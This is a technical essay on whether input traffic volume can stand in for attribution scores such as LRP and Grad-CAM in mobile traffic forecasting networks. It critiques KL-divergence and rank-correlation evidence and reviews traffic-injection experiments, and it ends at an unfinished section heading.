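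*Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context* (2023), a study of where drivers look, tested three common constants on one pair of maps. Two independent programs agreed on the results:

| Constant | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.53 |
| 0.00000012 | 5.14 |
| 0.00000000000000022 | 9.89 |

The increases are about what we would expect if 24% of the first map's total lay in cells where the second map was almost zero, because each tenfold reduction in the constant would then add about 0.24 × ln 10 = 0.55 to the KL value. A published KL value is hard to interpret without knowing the constant.

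A third program, used in earlier work on the same driving data, gave −2.71 with the largest constant, although a KL divergence can't be negative. With the same constant, it gave −2.77 for two identical images. Replacing it with a more accurate program changed the values for three gaze-prediction models from 1.92, 1.59 and 1.56 to 3.15, 2.63 and 2.33, but left the models in the same order. KL values from the same program can therefore still be useful to compare with each other.

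KL's sensitivity to zeros can make good predictions look worse than no prediction at all. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) recorded where 39 people looked in each of 300 photographs. A uniform map, which predicts that people look everywhere equally, had an average KL of 2.09. A map of where one person looked, used to predict the others, had a worse KL of 6.19, because one person looks at only a few spots in two seconds and the map is nearly empty in many places where others looked. The one-person map had a far better Pearson's correlation, at 0.53 against 0 for the uniform map.

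They also took the correct maps and set a quarter of the above-average pixels to zero. Pearson's correlation fell only to 0.85, but KL rose to 2.55, again worse than the uniform map's.

### Values or ranks

Rank correlations avoid this problem but are sensitive to inputs that hardly matter. For example, one of 100 inputs might have 90% of both the total size and the total score, while the other 99 have tiny shares and their order by size is unrelated to their order by score. Pearson's correlation is then close to 1, but Spearman's is only about 0.03 on average because nearly all the ranks belong to the tiny inputs.

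*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson's correlation over Kendall's because, when a language model classifies a sentence, many words can have nearly equal scores, and small differences between attribution methods are enough to swap their ranks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compromises by ranking the regions of each image, averaging the ranks over many images, and applying Pearson's correlation to the averages. Spearman's would rank the averages again, which treats a tiny gap between two regions the same as a large one. The two versions gave similar trends, and Pearson's was slightly more stable when regions were nearly tied.

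*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists top-k intersection and Kendall's and Spearman's rank correlations among the usual ways to test whether an attribution map stays similar after a small change to the input. It also cites an objection that these measures penalise changes in the map unfairly.

Pearson's correlation is not a safe default for judging size as a stand-in for attribution, though. In the example with 100 inputs, it is high because of a single input, so it would mislead someone who wanted to know which of the other 99 to check next. Top-k overlap for several values of k would show that size identifies the top input but not the ones ranked next.

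### What counts as a large divergence

A KL of 1.75 means little without something to compare it with. One useful yardstick is the divergence after shuffling, when the same scores are assigned to the inputs at random. Shuffling keeps the shape of the scores, including any nearly empty cells, and destroys only the connection with size. For KL, the average over all possible orders has a simple formula:

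average shuffled KL = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − (1/n) Σ ln qᵢ

The shuffled values change the verdict on the four-input example:

| Scores | KL | Average shuffled KL | JS | Average shuffled JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (same order) | 1.75 | 4.78 | 0.037 | 0.133 |
| B (reversed) | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.106 | 0.054 |
| C (same order) | 1.04 | 1.74 | 0.184 | 0.297 |

By both measures, A and C match size better than their shuffled versions do, and B matches it worse. A's KL of 1.75 is the lowest that any arrangement of its scores can produce, and B's KL of 0.46 is the highest for its scores. Uniform scores would be a poor baseline because their KL of 0.11 is lower than that of A, B or C, even though they contain no information about which input matters.

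A shuffled baseline would also help interpret a puzzling result in Stefani and colleagues' work. On chest X-rays, one network's heatmaps had an average JS similarity of 0.82 with a radiologist's gaze, but a Pearson correlation of −0.01. On bird photographs, another network's heatmaps had a lower JS similarity with human gaze, 0.61, but a correlation of 0.74. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the X-ray heatmaps cover the right region but have the wrong intensities within it. That may be true, but two unrelated maps can also have a high JS similarity if both are spread fairly evenly. In the four-input example, shuffling B's scores gives an average similarity of 0.92.

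Shuffling individual cells is too easy a test for maps in which neighbouring cells are alike, because it also destroys the map's smoothness. Bylinskii and colleagues also used a map from a different photograph as a control. Its Pearson correlation with the correct map was 0.20, compared with 0 for the uniform map, partly because people tend to look near the centre of any picture. For traffic, the equivalent control would compare present volumes with scores from a different time.

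Top-k overlap also has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which is k/n for two random rankings of n inputs. Krishna and colleagues computed the overlap of the top five features on a seven-feature dataset of criminal defendants. Random rankings would agree on 71% of the top five on average, and no two rankings could agree on less than 60%. The measured agreement also depends on the formula. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports intersection over union, which divides the number of shared inputs by the number that appear in either list. If two top fives share three inputs, the overlap is 0.6 but the intersection over union is 3/7, or 0.43.

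The same paper uses JS to find the images on which different models' attribution maps differ most. Calling a single pair of maps different requires a shuffled baseline, but finding these images doesn't, because it only involves comparing divergences with each other.

Shuffling shows whether size matches a score better than chance, but not whether it matches well enough to replace the score. The natural benchmark for that is how well two attribution methods agree on the same network. If size matched LRP about as well as integrated gradients did, it would be odd to reject size for its mismatch with LRP and keep integrated gradients.

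Agreement between attribution methods can be low. When Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions. Gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients but disagreed with the plain gradient, as expected if the first two measure contribution and the third measures sensitivity. A fair baseline for judging size would therefore be the agreement between two contribution methods.

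Adebayo and colleagues found that the structure of the input can dominate the scores even when the gradient is random, so another check is to use an untrained copy of the network. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces all of a network's convolutional and linear layers with random ones, recomputes the attribution map, and measures Spearman's correlation between the absolute scores before and after. Comparing input size with the scores from both networks would show how much of the match between size and score depends on training.

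## Comparing relevance with traffic volume in trained forecasters

Moghadas and colleagues compared input size with attribution score in 1,764 networks that forecast mobile phone traffic. They computed relevance scores with LRP and measured how much the spatial distributions of relevance and traffic differed. The differences were large, so they rejected traffic volume as a proxy for relevance.

### The data and the forecasters

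One dataset, from Telecom Italia, covers internet activity in Milan at 1,728 masts. The other covers traffic from apps such as YouTube and WhatsApp at more than 400 masts in an unnamed European metropolitan area in 2019. Both give traffic in ten-minute steps and divide the region into square cells 325 metres wide, with 10,000 cells in Milan and 3,400 in the other region.

The study's relevance scores for base stations are actually scores for map cells. Both datasets spread the masts' traffic over the cells with a Voronoi tessellation, which assigns every point on the map to its nearest mast. A mast covers about six cells on average in Milan and eight in the European region, so neighbouring cells often share a mast.

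In each region, Moghadas and colleagues chose an area of 21 × 21 cells and trained a separate network for each of its 441 cells. Each network receives the traffic in the 5 × 5 grid around its cell at the three most recent time steps (75 inputs) and forecasts traffic only in the central cell. With two kinds of forecaster and two datasets, there are 4 × 441 = 1,764 networks.

The traffic forecaster is trained to minimise the average absolute error. The capacity forecaster estimates how much capacity an operator should set aside, and its training penalises both unused capacity and unmet demand. Moghadas and colleagues balanced the two penalties so that demand would exceed capacity about 1% of the time in Milan and 3% in the European region. The capacity forecaster is therefore trained to output values above the expected traffic.

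According to Moghadas Gholian's notes on the released code, the team chose each area so that its 5 × 5 grids had similar distributions of load. An area with one exceptionally busy spot, such as a stadium, would probably not have qualified. Volume should work best as a substitute for relevance in such areas, because their inputs differ greatly in size.

### From 75 scores to one map

LRP scores each of the 75 inputs, giving three 5 × 5 maps per forecast. Moghadas and colleagues combined these into one map by smoothing them over time with a factor of 0.3. Ordinary exponential smoothing would multiply the latest map by 0.3, the one before it by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the oldest by 0.147, so the latest map would have 46% of the total weight. In their 2025 follow-up, Moghadas Gholian and colleagues kept only the latest map.

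Before smoothing, older inputs usually had lower scores. This is some evidence against using size as a stand-in for the score, because a cell's traffic tends to change little in ten or twenty minutes, so inputs of similar size would have had different scores depending on their age. But an operator or an attacker has to choose between cells rather than between time steps, and the difference by age doesn't help with that choice.

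### The measured divergence

For each time step, Moghadas and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the distributions of traffic volumes and relevance scores. These are the results over the whole test sets, which cover about 12 days in Milan and 3 days in the European region:

| Forecaster | Average KL | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Milan, capacity | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| Milan, traffic | 8.5 | 2.0 |
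| European region, capacity | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| European region, traffic | 12.2 | 2.0 |

Two heatmaps from time step 394 in the European data illustrate the mismatch between relevance and traffic. One shows the relevance of the 25 cells in a grid and the other shows their traffic, both on a colour scale from 0 to 1. The patterns clearly differ, but the heatmaps cover only one grid at one time step.

The forecasters in the two European rows received the same traffic, so the gap between 4.9 and 12.2 must come from the networks, not from traffic volume. The gap in Milan is much smaller, though, and even a large gap doesn't mean that the two forecasters rank the cells differently.

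### Why relevance can diverge from volume

LRP multiplies each input by something that depends on the network. We can therefore write the relevance of cell i as its volume times a factor rᵢ, its relevance per unit of traffic. Let pᵢ be the cell's share of the volume. If all the scores are positive, its share of the relevance is pᵢrᵢ / Σpₖrₖ, and substituting this into the KL divergence from volumes to scores gives

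KL = ln(Σ pᵢrᵢ) − Σ pᵢ ln rᵢ

The first term is the logarithm of the volume-weighted arithmetic mean of the factors, and the second is the logarithm of their volume-weighted geometric mean. The two means are equal only if every cell has the same factor, so the KL divergence measures how much relevance per gigabyte varies between cells.

In natural logarithms, a KL of 7.8 means that the arithmetic mean is about 2,400 times the geometric mean, and a KL of 12.2 means that it is about 200,000 times. If the figures are divergences of this kind, the learned weights far outweigh volume in at least some cells.

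A few factors close to zero are enough to produce such ratios, because they drag down the geometric mean but hardly affect the arithmetic one. The bound on the smallest share, e^(−KL), gives an idea of how empty some cells must be:

| Forecaster | Smallest share, natural logarithms | Smallest share, base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Milan, capacity | below 0.0004 | below 0.0045 |
| Milan, traffic | below 0.0002 | below 0.0028 |
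| European region, capacity | below 0.007 | below 0.033 |
| European region, traffic | below 0.000005 | below 0.0002 |

If all 25 cells were equal, each would have a share of 0.04. The KL values are averages over many time steps, so strictly speaking, the limits apply to the geometric mean of the smallest share over those steps. With base-2 logarithms, the limit for the European capacity forecaster is barely below an equal share, so it adds almost no information.

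### What the figures leave open

The paper doesn't specify the direction of the divergence, the base of the logarithm, or how zeros and negative scores were handled. Moghadas Gholian's notes on the code describe the data and the models but not this calculation. Other researchers could recompute the Milan half of the table because those data are public, but the European data are not.

The direction of the divergence affects which cells caused the high values. If it runs from scores to volumes, a high value requires some cells with almost no traffic to have substantial relevance. That would be surprising, because LRP multiplies by the traffic. If it runs from volumes to scores, a high value only requires some cells with ordinary traffic to have almost no relevance. This seems more likely for a network that forecasts one cell from its neighbours.

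Suppose the divergence is KL(traffic ‖ relevance), in natural logarithms, and all 25 cells have equal traffic. Suppose also that some cells have practically no relevance and the others share it equally. The number of cells without relevance that gives a KL of 7.8 then depends on the constant that replaces zero. It is about 16 with a constant of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and about 6 with 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the KL alone doesn't show how many cells the network uses.

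Negative scores add to the uncertainty. The basic LRP rule can produce them, and setting them to zero instead of taking their absolute values could have increased the divergence.

In the 2025 paper, Moghadas Gholian and colleagues also tried LRP-γ, a version of LRP that increases each positive weight by γ times its value and leaves negative weights unchanged. As γ grows, the negative contributions start to disappear. Such scores would be easier to turn into shares, but they would understate the effect of any cell that lowers the forecast.

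Cells that share a mast cause a further problem. Suppose two cells always have the same traffic. One network might use only the first cell, while another gives each cell half the weight. Both make the same forecasts, so training doesn't favor either. With equal weights, the KL from volumes to scores is zero. With all the weight on one cell, it is about 7.3, close to the Milan results, if the constant is 0.00000012.

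The mismatch is real, because adding traffic to only one of the cells would affect the two networks differently. But it comes from an arbitrary choice during training and could vanish if someone retrained the network. Adding up the scores and volumes of each mast's cells would make the comparison more stable. It would also fit the practical question better, since an attacker can overload a mast but not an individual map square.

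According to Higgs and colleagues, correlated inputs, aggregation over space or time, and the loss of signs can distort explanations of forecasts. The traffic comparison has correlated cells and smoothing over time, and it may also have lost the signs.

### Which version of the shortcut fails

Relevance is not proportional to volume in any of the four settings, even allowing for uncertainty about how the divergence was calculated. For example, if the divergence is in base 2 and runs from volumes to scores, the lowest value, 4.9, would still mean that the arithmetic mean of the factors relating volume to relevance was about 30 times their geometric mean.

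The ranking claim is still open. If traffic differs only slightly between cells and six of the 25 have no relevance, those six could be the quietest cells or the busiest. The KL would be about the same in both cases, but volume could still rank the cells perfectly in the first, while in the second the busiest cell would have no relevance. Moghadas and colleagues don't report how often the busiest cell had the highest relevance score, which would have distinguished the two cases.

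The paper also doesn't report a shuffled comparison, so we can't tell whether volumes match the scores better than chance. Elsewhere, it suggests using KL to check whether a retrained model still has similar explanations, which would have provided another useful baseline. If two trainings of the same forecaster had a KL of 7 between their relevance maps, a KL of 7.8 between relevance and volume would be much weaker evidence that volume is a poor substitute for relevance.

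The 2025 paper says that the earlier KL test gave similar results to a new test, which found rank correlations near zero between traffic volume and the damage from injected traffic. But the KL test doesn't measure rank order, so it could not have shown a near-zero rank correlation. It also compares volume with relevance scores rather than with damage from injected traffic.

Volume may well be a poor guide to the ranking too. The networks forecast traffic in the central cell, and that cell's own recent traffic is an obvious basis for the forecast, however busy its neighbours are. A rule that always picks the central cell might therefore beat one that picks the busiest. It would be a good baseline for any new test, since it requires no more information about the network than volume does.

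### Size and age in a single traffic series

Other researchers have studied forecasters that use only one traffic series. The inputs are earlier values of the quantity being predicted, so the question is whether the network relies most on the moments with the highest load.

In *Toward Native Explainable and Robust AI in 6G Networks*, Fiandrino, Attanasio and colleagues (2022) used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a series in order and carries information forward in an internal memory. It forecast the load three minutes ahead from the previous hour's 20 values. They computed scores with LRP and with SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. By both methods, the oldest and newest values were more relevant than those in the middle. They describe the most relevant loads as either very low and old or very high and recent.

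If very low loads are among the most relevant inputs, ranking inputs by volume puts some of the most relevant ones last. But the relevance of these loads may have more to do with their age than their size. In the LRP example, the load climbs from about 60 to 72 over the hour, so the oldest values are also among the lowest. An hour of falling traffic would help separate the effects of age and size, because the oldest values would then be the highest.

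The example also shows why size is unlikely to predict relevance in a short series. The highest of the 20 values is only 21% above the lowest, so if the network's factors for two inputs differ by more than that, they can reverse the inputs' ranking by size. Volumes at different masts can differ much more, so a failure in a single series doesn't imply an equally bad failure on a map.

Rescaling the data could change the conclusion again. If engineers standardise the data first, very low and very high loads both become inputs of large magnitude. High relevance at both extremes would then be evidence that input magnitude is a good guide to relevance and traffic volume is not. Researchers who test the shortcut therefore need to report sizes both in gigabytes and as the network receives them.

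In *AICHRONOLENS*, Fernández Pérez, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) looked for a general relationship between scores and traffic loads. They trained a similar LSTM and sorted its LRP score profiles into four clusters. Within each cluster, very different traffic sequences produced similar scores, and the researchers found no unique relationship between the two. SHAP gave the same result. The researchers suggest that either the attribution methods miss something important or the model is inadequate. But a score also depends on how the network responds to each input, so there is no reason to expect traffic alone to determine it.

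Their tool, AIChronoLens, then correlates the scores with a more elaborate description of the input called a Gramian angular field. To build the field, the tool rescales the n values in a window to run from −1 to 1 and turns each into an angle φᵢ whose cosine is the rescaled value. The field is an n × n table with cos(φᵢ + φⱼ) in row i and column j. The tool computes Pearson's correlation between each row and the scores.

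One row of this table shows the relationship between size and score directly. The highest value in the window becomes 1, so its angle is zero and its row contains cos(φⱼ), which is just the rescaled series. The correlation for that row is therefore the ordinary correlation between load and score. The lowest value becomes −1, and its row contains the same series with the signs reversed. The method therefore produces both positive and negative correlations at one moment, so their strength matters more than their signs.

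Fernández Pérez and colleagues compared six LSTMs, with three sizes of network and two learning rates (how much training adjusts the weights at each step):

| LSTM units | Average error, learning rate 0.0001 | Average error, learning rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 1.09 | 0.95 |

At the lower learning rate, the correlations tended towards 1 or −1, while at the higher rate they clustered around zero, whatever the size of the network. (The paper's introduction has this reversed, but its detailed results and its discussion of the figure both support the version given here.) The models trained at the higher rate were also the more accurate forecasters, so better accuracy went with a weaker link between scores and loads. This comes from only six models and one dataset, but it hints that a good match between scores and size isn't a sign of a good forecaster.

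Even a strong correlation between relevance and load in a single series may not be due to size. Fernández Pérez and colleagues found that SHAP gave high relevance to the most recent values. If relevance rises towards the present regardless of load, it will correlate positively with load while traffic climbs in the morning and negatively while it falls in the evening. Someone who looked only at the morning could wrongly conclude that the network relies on high loads.

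### The same inputs in different networks

Petrella, Miozzo and Dini (2024), in *Mobile Traffic Prediction at the Edge through Distributed and Deep Transfer Learning*, applied LRP to different networks with the same kinds of input, from base stations in Barcelona, but didn't compare relevance with input values. The inputs included the number of users, the share of radio resources in use and a measure of the transmission settings.

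LRP attributed a convolutional network's forecasts of the number of users mainly to earlier numbers of users. It attributed a recurrent network's forecasts of the same quantity mainly to the share of resources in use for downloads. The convolutional network also relied more on older observations when forecasting 28 minutes further ahead. Ranking the inputs by size alone would give the same order for both networks and both forecasts.

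Petrella and colleagues squared their scores and averaged them over a whole dataset, so these results can't show whether relevance followed the inputs from moment to moment. An input's position may also influence its relevance. The download transmission settings ranked high in the convolutional network, and Petrella and colleagues think this was probably due in part to their place in the middle of the input table. If so, the central cell of a 5 × 5 traffic grid might have a similar advantage in a convolutional forecaster, in addition to being the cell to forecast.

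Attribution scores can also match input size because of a flaw in the attribution method. *TimeSliver* (2026) presents a network that classifies time series and produces its own attribution scores, and warns that large but irrelevant stretches of input can inflate such scores. To prevent this, the network converts the series into symbols and counts how often each occurs in a segment. When raw values replaced the counts, the classifier was just as accurate, but the quality of its explanations fell by 17% on average across four synthetic datasets.

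LRP multiplies by the input, so large inputs may inflate its scores. This should make relevance look more like traffic volume than it really is. Relevance still diverged widely from volume in the traffic forecasters, which strengthens the case against treating the two as proportional.

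## Changing the inputs of the forecasters one at a time

An operator who has a copy of a forecaster can find its most influential masts without an attribution method by adding traffic to one map cell, running the forecaster again and measuring how much worse the forecast gets. Repeating this for every cell gives a brute-force ranking, which doesn't depend on a choice between LRP and some other formula. Moghadas Gholian and colleagues built such rankings in 2025, using the two datasets and two kinds of forecaster from the 2023 study, and compared them with traffic volume.

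### Injecting traffic into one cell

Each forecaster predicts the traffic in the central cell of a 5 × 5 grid. At each time step, the researchers injected traffic into one of the 25 cells, recomputed the forecast and its error, and repeated this for each of the other cells. They ranked the cells by two kinds of damage. Over-provision means that the forecast exceeds the real demand, so the operator pays for idle capacity. Under-provision, which usually costs an operator more, means that the forecast falls short of demand, so customers get worse service than the operator promised.

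The researchers only added traffic. An attacker can add traffic with hacked phones or other connected devices, but removing it would require jamming a mast's radio signals, which is easy to detect.

The experiment used five injection levels, the highest 100 times the lowest. At each level, the researchers added traffic to a single cell, in an amount comparable to the total added by a standard attack, the fast gradient sign method. That attack adds the same small amount to every cell where more traffic would increase the forecaster's error.

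Brute force took 25 times as much computation as the other methods. The researchers treat it as an ideal benchmark, because a real attacker can't go back in time and try a different cell. The extra computation is less of an obstacle for an operator. Training 441 of these networks took about four hours, or 33 seconds each, so running one of them 25 times should take very little time. Brute force would need much more computation for a forecaster that takes in thousands of cells at once.

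### Volume against damage

For every grid, the researchers used Spearman's correlation to compare the ranking of cells by volume with the ranking by under-provision. The last column of the table gives a limit calculated from their averages and standard deviations.

| Forecaster | Average correlation | Standard deviation | Correlations of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, capacity | −0.05 | 0.16 | at most 8% |
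| Milan, traffic | −0.04 | 0.15 | at most 7% |
| European region, capacity | 0.01 | 0.22 | at most 17% |
| European region, traffic | −0.06 | 0.15 | at most 7% |

If two rankings of n cells are unrelated, their correlation averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.20 for 25 cells. The measured averages are all close to zero, and their standard deviations are near or below 0.20. Volume therefore predicted under-provision about as well as a random order.

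The standard deviations are too small for an average near zero to result from strong positive correlations in many grids and strong negative ones in many others. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of values at least t above the average can't exceed σ²/(σ² + t²), where σ is the standard deviation. The last column gives these limits, assuming that the standard deviations describe the correlations of individual grids and time steps. Volume could have been a good guide in a few cases, but not in most.

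The averages also count against the top-input claim, though less directly. If the busiest cell always did the most damage and the other 24 were in random order, the correlation would average about 0.12. A correlation that small would be hard to detect in one grid but should show up in an average over hundreds of grids and time steps, and the highest measured average was 0.01. The busiest cell could still do the most damage if the other cells tended towards the reverse order.

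Choosing the quietest cells would be no better, since reversing the volume ranking only changes the sign of each correlation. But a rank correlation could also be close to zero if the busiest and quietest cells both did more damage than those in between. So the table doesn't quite support the broader conclusion of Moghadas Gholian and colleagues that neither high nor low traffic makes a mast more vulnerable.

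The standard deviations also suggest that the forecasters probably respond differently to cells that share a mast. In Milan a mast covers about six cells on average, so a typical grid would contain only four or five masts. If cells of the same mast had both similar traffic and similar effects on the forecast, each grid would in effect compare four or five masts instead of 25 cells, and chance alone would make the correlations vary with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Even with ten masts per grid, it would be about 0.33. The measured values are much lower.

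A more realistic test would inject traffic into all the cells of a mast together, since an attacker can't overload just one of them.

### Damage in one direction

The table covers only under-provision. Extra traffic in a cell can cause this only if it lowers the forecast, so the most damaging cells are those with a negative effect, and cells with a positive effect rank at the bottom, however strong that effect is. This makes the test awkward for volume, which has no sign and can't distinguish cells that lower the forecast from cells that raise it.

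Here is a made-up case with five cells. The forecast is already below demand, so raising it reduces the damage.

| Traffic in the cell | Change in forecast after injection | Rank by traffic | Rank by under-provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | +4 | 2 | 5 |
| 30 | +3 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | +2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | +1 | 5 | 2 |

The busiest cell does the most damage, and busier cells always have stronger effects on the forecast. Yet the correlation between the two rankings is exactly zero. The pattern is probably less neat in real forecasters, but the example shows that volume can be closely linked to the strength of a cell's influence even when the correlation with under-provision is near zero.

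The capacity forecasters could also produce ties in the damage ranking. The researchers calibrated the Milan version so that demand exceeds the forecast only about 1% of the time, so a small injection would often leave the forecast above demand, whichever cell received it. If the ranking counts only actual shortfalls, all 25 cells would then tie at zero damage, and their order would be arbitrary. Many such ties would push the correlation towards zero, regardless of what the forecaster had learned.

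Ties are less of a concern for the traffic forecasters. Training them to minimise the average absolute error pushes their forecasts towards the median, so about half of the forecasts should be too low. The correlations for these forecasters were also close to zero, so ties can't be the whole explanation.

Moghadas Gholian and colleagues didn't publish the same table for over-provision, but a rough prediction is possible. A small injection changes the forecast nearly in proportion to the amount added. If both rankings ordered the cells by that change, one would be the reverse of the other, and the correlations with volume for over-provision would be 0.05, 0.04, −0.01 and 0.06, which are just as negligible. Larger injections could break this symmetry by switching units in the network on or off.

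### The same amount for every cell

A second limitation is that the injections add the same small amount to every cell. This measures sensitivity, so size can predict the result only if busier cells have systematically larger or smaller gradients.

So volume could still be a fairly good guide to contribution, despite the near-zero correlations. The researchers could have tested contribution by setting each cell to zero, as if its mast had stopped reporting.

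Equal injections suit the question Moghadas Gholian and colleagues asked, because an attacker with a fixed number of hacked phones can generate about the same traffic anywhere. But an operator can't use equal injections to find out which mast's failure would most affect a forecast.

In *CHRONOPROF*, other researchers at the same institute (Fernández, Bravo Aramburu and colleagues, 2025) describe the influence of an input's magnitude as a key limitation of existing attribution methods. Their tool builds a linear approximation of the network around each observation, and its explanations don't depend on how large the inputs are. They say this reveals the real influence of the model's parameters on the output.

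This makes sense for someone planning to inject traffic, since the slope of the linear approximation determines the damage, but it would be a mistake for explaining the current forecast, because an input's size is part of its contribution.

### How the attribution methods did

Volume's failure to stand in for attribution scores would matter less if attribution methods failed too. Moghadas Gholian and colleagues tested four of them against brute force: LRP, SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM. LIME changes the inputs many times and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. Grad-CAM normally highlights the regions of a photograph that support a label, so the researchers adapted it to forecasts. They injected traffic into the cell with the highest score for over-provision and the cell with the lowest score for under-provision.

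The modified Grad-CAM uses the network's first convolutional layer. If A is a unit's activation in that layer and G is the gradient of the forecast with respect to it, the method computes A × G for every unit. It then passes these products back to the map cells through the layer's own weights. With wᵢⱼ as the weight from cell i to unit j, the score of cell i is roughly

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × Aⱼ × Gⱼ

Without Aⱼ, this would be the ordinary gradient for cell i. Traffic affects the score through the activations, which combine several cells, but the cell's own volume isn't a separate factor as it is in gradient times input.

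In the first comparison, the researchers checked how often the cell that did the most damage was among a method's top three. Random guessing would achieve this 12% of the time (three of 25 cells). For over-provision in Milan, Grad-CAM's rate was close to 100% with small injections but fell as the injections grew, and at the highest level LRP did slightly better than the other methods. For under-provision, Grad-CAM consistently beat LRP.

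In the second comparison, the researchers injected traffic into the cell each method picked and measured how much the forecast error increased. They looked at the 90th percentile of the increase, so the results describe the worst-hit cases.

| Damage | Small injections | Larger injections |
|---|---|---|
| Over-provision, Milan | Grad-CAM and LRP nearly match brute force | LRP beats Grad-CAM |
| Over-provision, European region | Grad-CAM slightly ahead of LRP | Grad-CAM slightly ahead of LRP |
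| Under-provision, both regions | Grad-CAM nearly matches brute force | Grad-CAM still generally best, but less effective |

SHAP and LIME did no better than picking a cell at random for either kind of damage, and LRP did no better than random for under-provision. But with the right cell, adding about 20% to the average traffic increased the forecast error by as much as 250%.

Grad-CAM's success with small injections fits its formula, because small injections test sensitivity and Grad-CAM's score is close to a gradient. LRP and SHAP measure contribution, which is different from sensitivity. LRP's better results with large injections may be related to the γ rule, one of the two versions of LRP the researchers used. This rule emphasises positive weights, which keep raising a unit's total as a cell's traffic grows. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

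The researchers also adjusted Grad-CAM's rankings using the gradient of the central cell, and under certain conditions swapped the over-provision ranking with the under-provision one. They describe no such adjustment for LRP, SHAP or LIME. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage, especially for under-provision, may therefore come from the extra information about signs.

They also left out the most obvious method for small injections, picking the cell with the largest gradient. For a small enough injection, its ranking should almost match the brute-force one. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether Grad-CAM offers anything beyond the plain gradient.

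This comparison also lacks a baseline that always picks the central cell. That rule would sometimes be wrong, since both brute force and Grad-CAM ranked the bottom-right corner cell first in one Milan grid at time step 1,000. But without the rule's overall success rate, Grad-CAM's nearly perfect top-three rate is hard to judge. If the central cell were the most damaging one 90% of the time, a method could reach 90% by always picking it.

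These results weaken the link that Moghadas Gholian and colleagues draw between the new test and the earlier KL divergences. A mismatch between volume and LRP scores would be evidence of a mismatch between volume and damage only if LRP scores predicted the damage. LRP scores predicted under-provision, the only damage in the correlation table, no better than chance.

These results also make it harder to single out volume for criticism. On this test of under-provision, volume, LRP, SHAP and LIME all did about as well as guessing, and only volume requires no computation. The case for using an attribution score here rests on Grad-CAM, and for over-provision also on LRP.

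### The earlier injection tests

Moghadas and colleagues had already injected traffic into the forecasters in 2023, but less systematically. In four grids, they compared the effects of adding traffic to the cells with the highest and lowest LRP scores and of two standard attacks that add traffic across the whole grid. For the traffic forecaster, the whole-grid attacks increased the error most, and adding traffic to the lowest-scoring cell increased it least. LRP could therefore separate influential cells from less influential ones, at least at the extremes.

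The results for the capacity forecaster are harder to reconcile with the later study. In 2023, injecting traffic into the cell with the highest LRP score often caused under-provision. In 2025, the researchers used the highest-scoring cell to cause over-provision and the lowest-scoring one to cause under-provision. For causing under-provision, choosing the cell by LRP score was no better than choosing one at random.

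Differences in method could explain this. The 2023 scores combined three time steps, while the 2025 scores came only from the latest one. If the earlier calculation also lost the signs of the scores, a cell that strongly lowered the forecast could have had the highest score. The injections were also generally larger in 2023 (0.01 to 0.2) than in 2025 (0.001 to 0.1). Until someone reruns both versions on the same grids, the 2023 results are weak evidence that LRP identifies the cells that cause under-provision.

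### Choosing which masts to monitor

The injection tests are meant to find which inputs an attacker should change. An operator may instead want to know which inputs to keep, because collecting data from every mast and training a network for each one is expensive. No one is attacking the forecaster in this case, so the objection about equal injections doesn't apply.

Moghadas Gholian, Fiandrino and Widmer (2025), in *A Scalable DNN Training Framework for Traffic Forecasting in Mobile Networks*, used LRP to choose which masts' traffic to use as input. They first grouped masts whose traffic follows similar patterns over time, comparing them with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of two series so that similar rises and falls line up. They then trained one network per group to forecast the traffic at all the group's masts from the traffic at the few that LRP identified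 as most influential.

The method needed about 81% fewer monitored masts than existing forecasters, with competitive accuracy. This is the most practical use of attribution scores in this line of work, since the scores helped make a decision that saves an operator money. But the 81% reduction comes from the whole method. Grouping masts with similar traffic already makes many of them redundant as inputs, so the figure doesn't show how much of the reduction depended on LRP.

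It also doesn't show that choosing masts by LRP score works better than choosing them by traffic volume. LRP scores include the input itself, so if the networks received raw volumes, busy masts would tend to get higher scores. Busy masts may also be useful inputs, for example because their traffic is less erratic or because they account for much of the total error. Picking the busiest masts in each group might therefore work nearly as well.

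Neither 2025 study tested choosing the busiest masts. The DEEXP study compared 13 ways of distributing the extra traffic, including two random ones, but none that put it into the busiest cell. The input-selection study reports its savings relative to existing forecasters. The injection tests therefore show that some attribution scores can guide a decision better than chance, but neither study shows how much better they are than input size.

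More recent work doesn't appear to have filled the gap. IMDEA Networks' *Scalable and Explainable Deep Neural Network Frameworks for Mobile Traffic Forecasting* (2026) summarises Moghadas Gholian's doctoral thesis, which adds attackers who can make a limited number of moves, each to a neighbouring mast. One is greedy, and the other uses relevance scores to plan ahead. The summary doesn't mention an attacker who simply heads for the busiest mast within reach, although someone without access to the forecaster would probably do that.

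The comparison would require hardly any new computation for the injection tests, because the brute-force runs already measured the damage from every cell at every time step. The researchers would only have to look up the damage for the busiest cell and compare it with the results for Grad-CAM, LRP and a random cell. For input selection, they would have to retrain the networks with the busiest masts in each group as inputs.

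A fair comparison would also count the damage to every forecast that uses a cell. A cell can belong to up to 25 overlapping grids, so traffic injected there can distort up to 25 forecasts. Moghadas Gholian and colleagues calculated each cell's average damage across all the grids that contain it. In the European region, the colour scales of their damage maps span roughly a factor of three, so injecting traffic into some cells does much more harm than injecting it into others. They didn't compare these averages with traffic volume, which would show whether extra traffic does the most harm in the busiest parts of a city.

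## Experiments where the right answer is known

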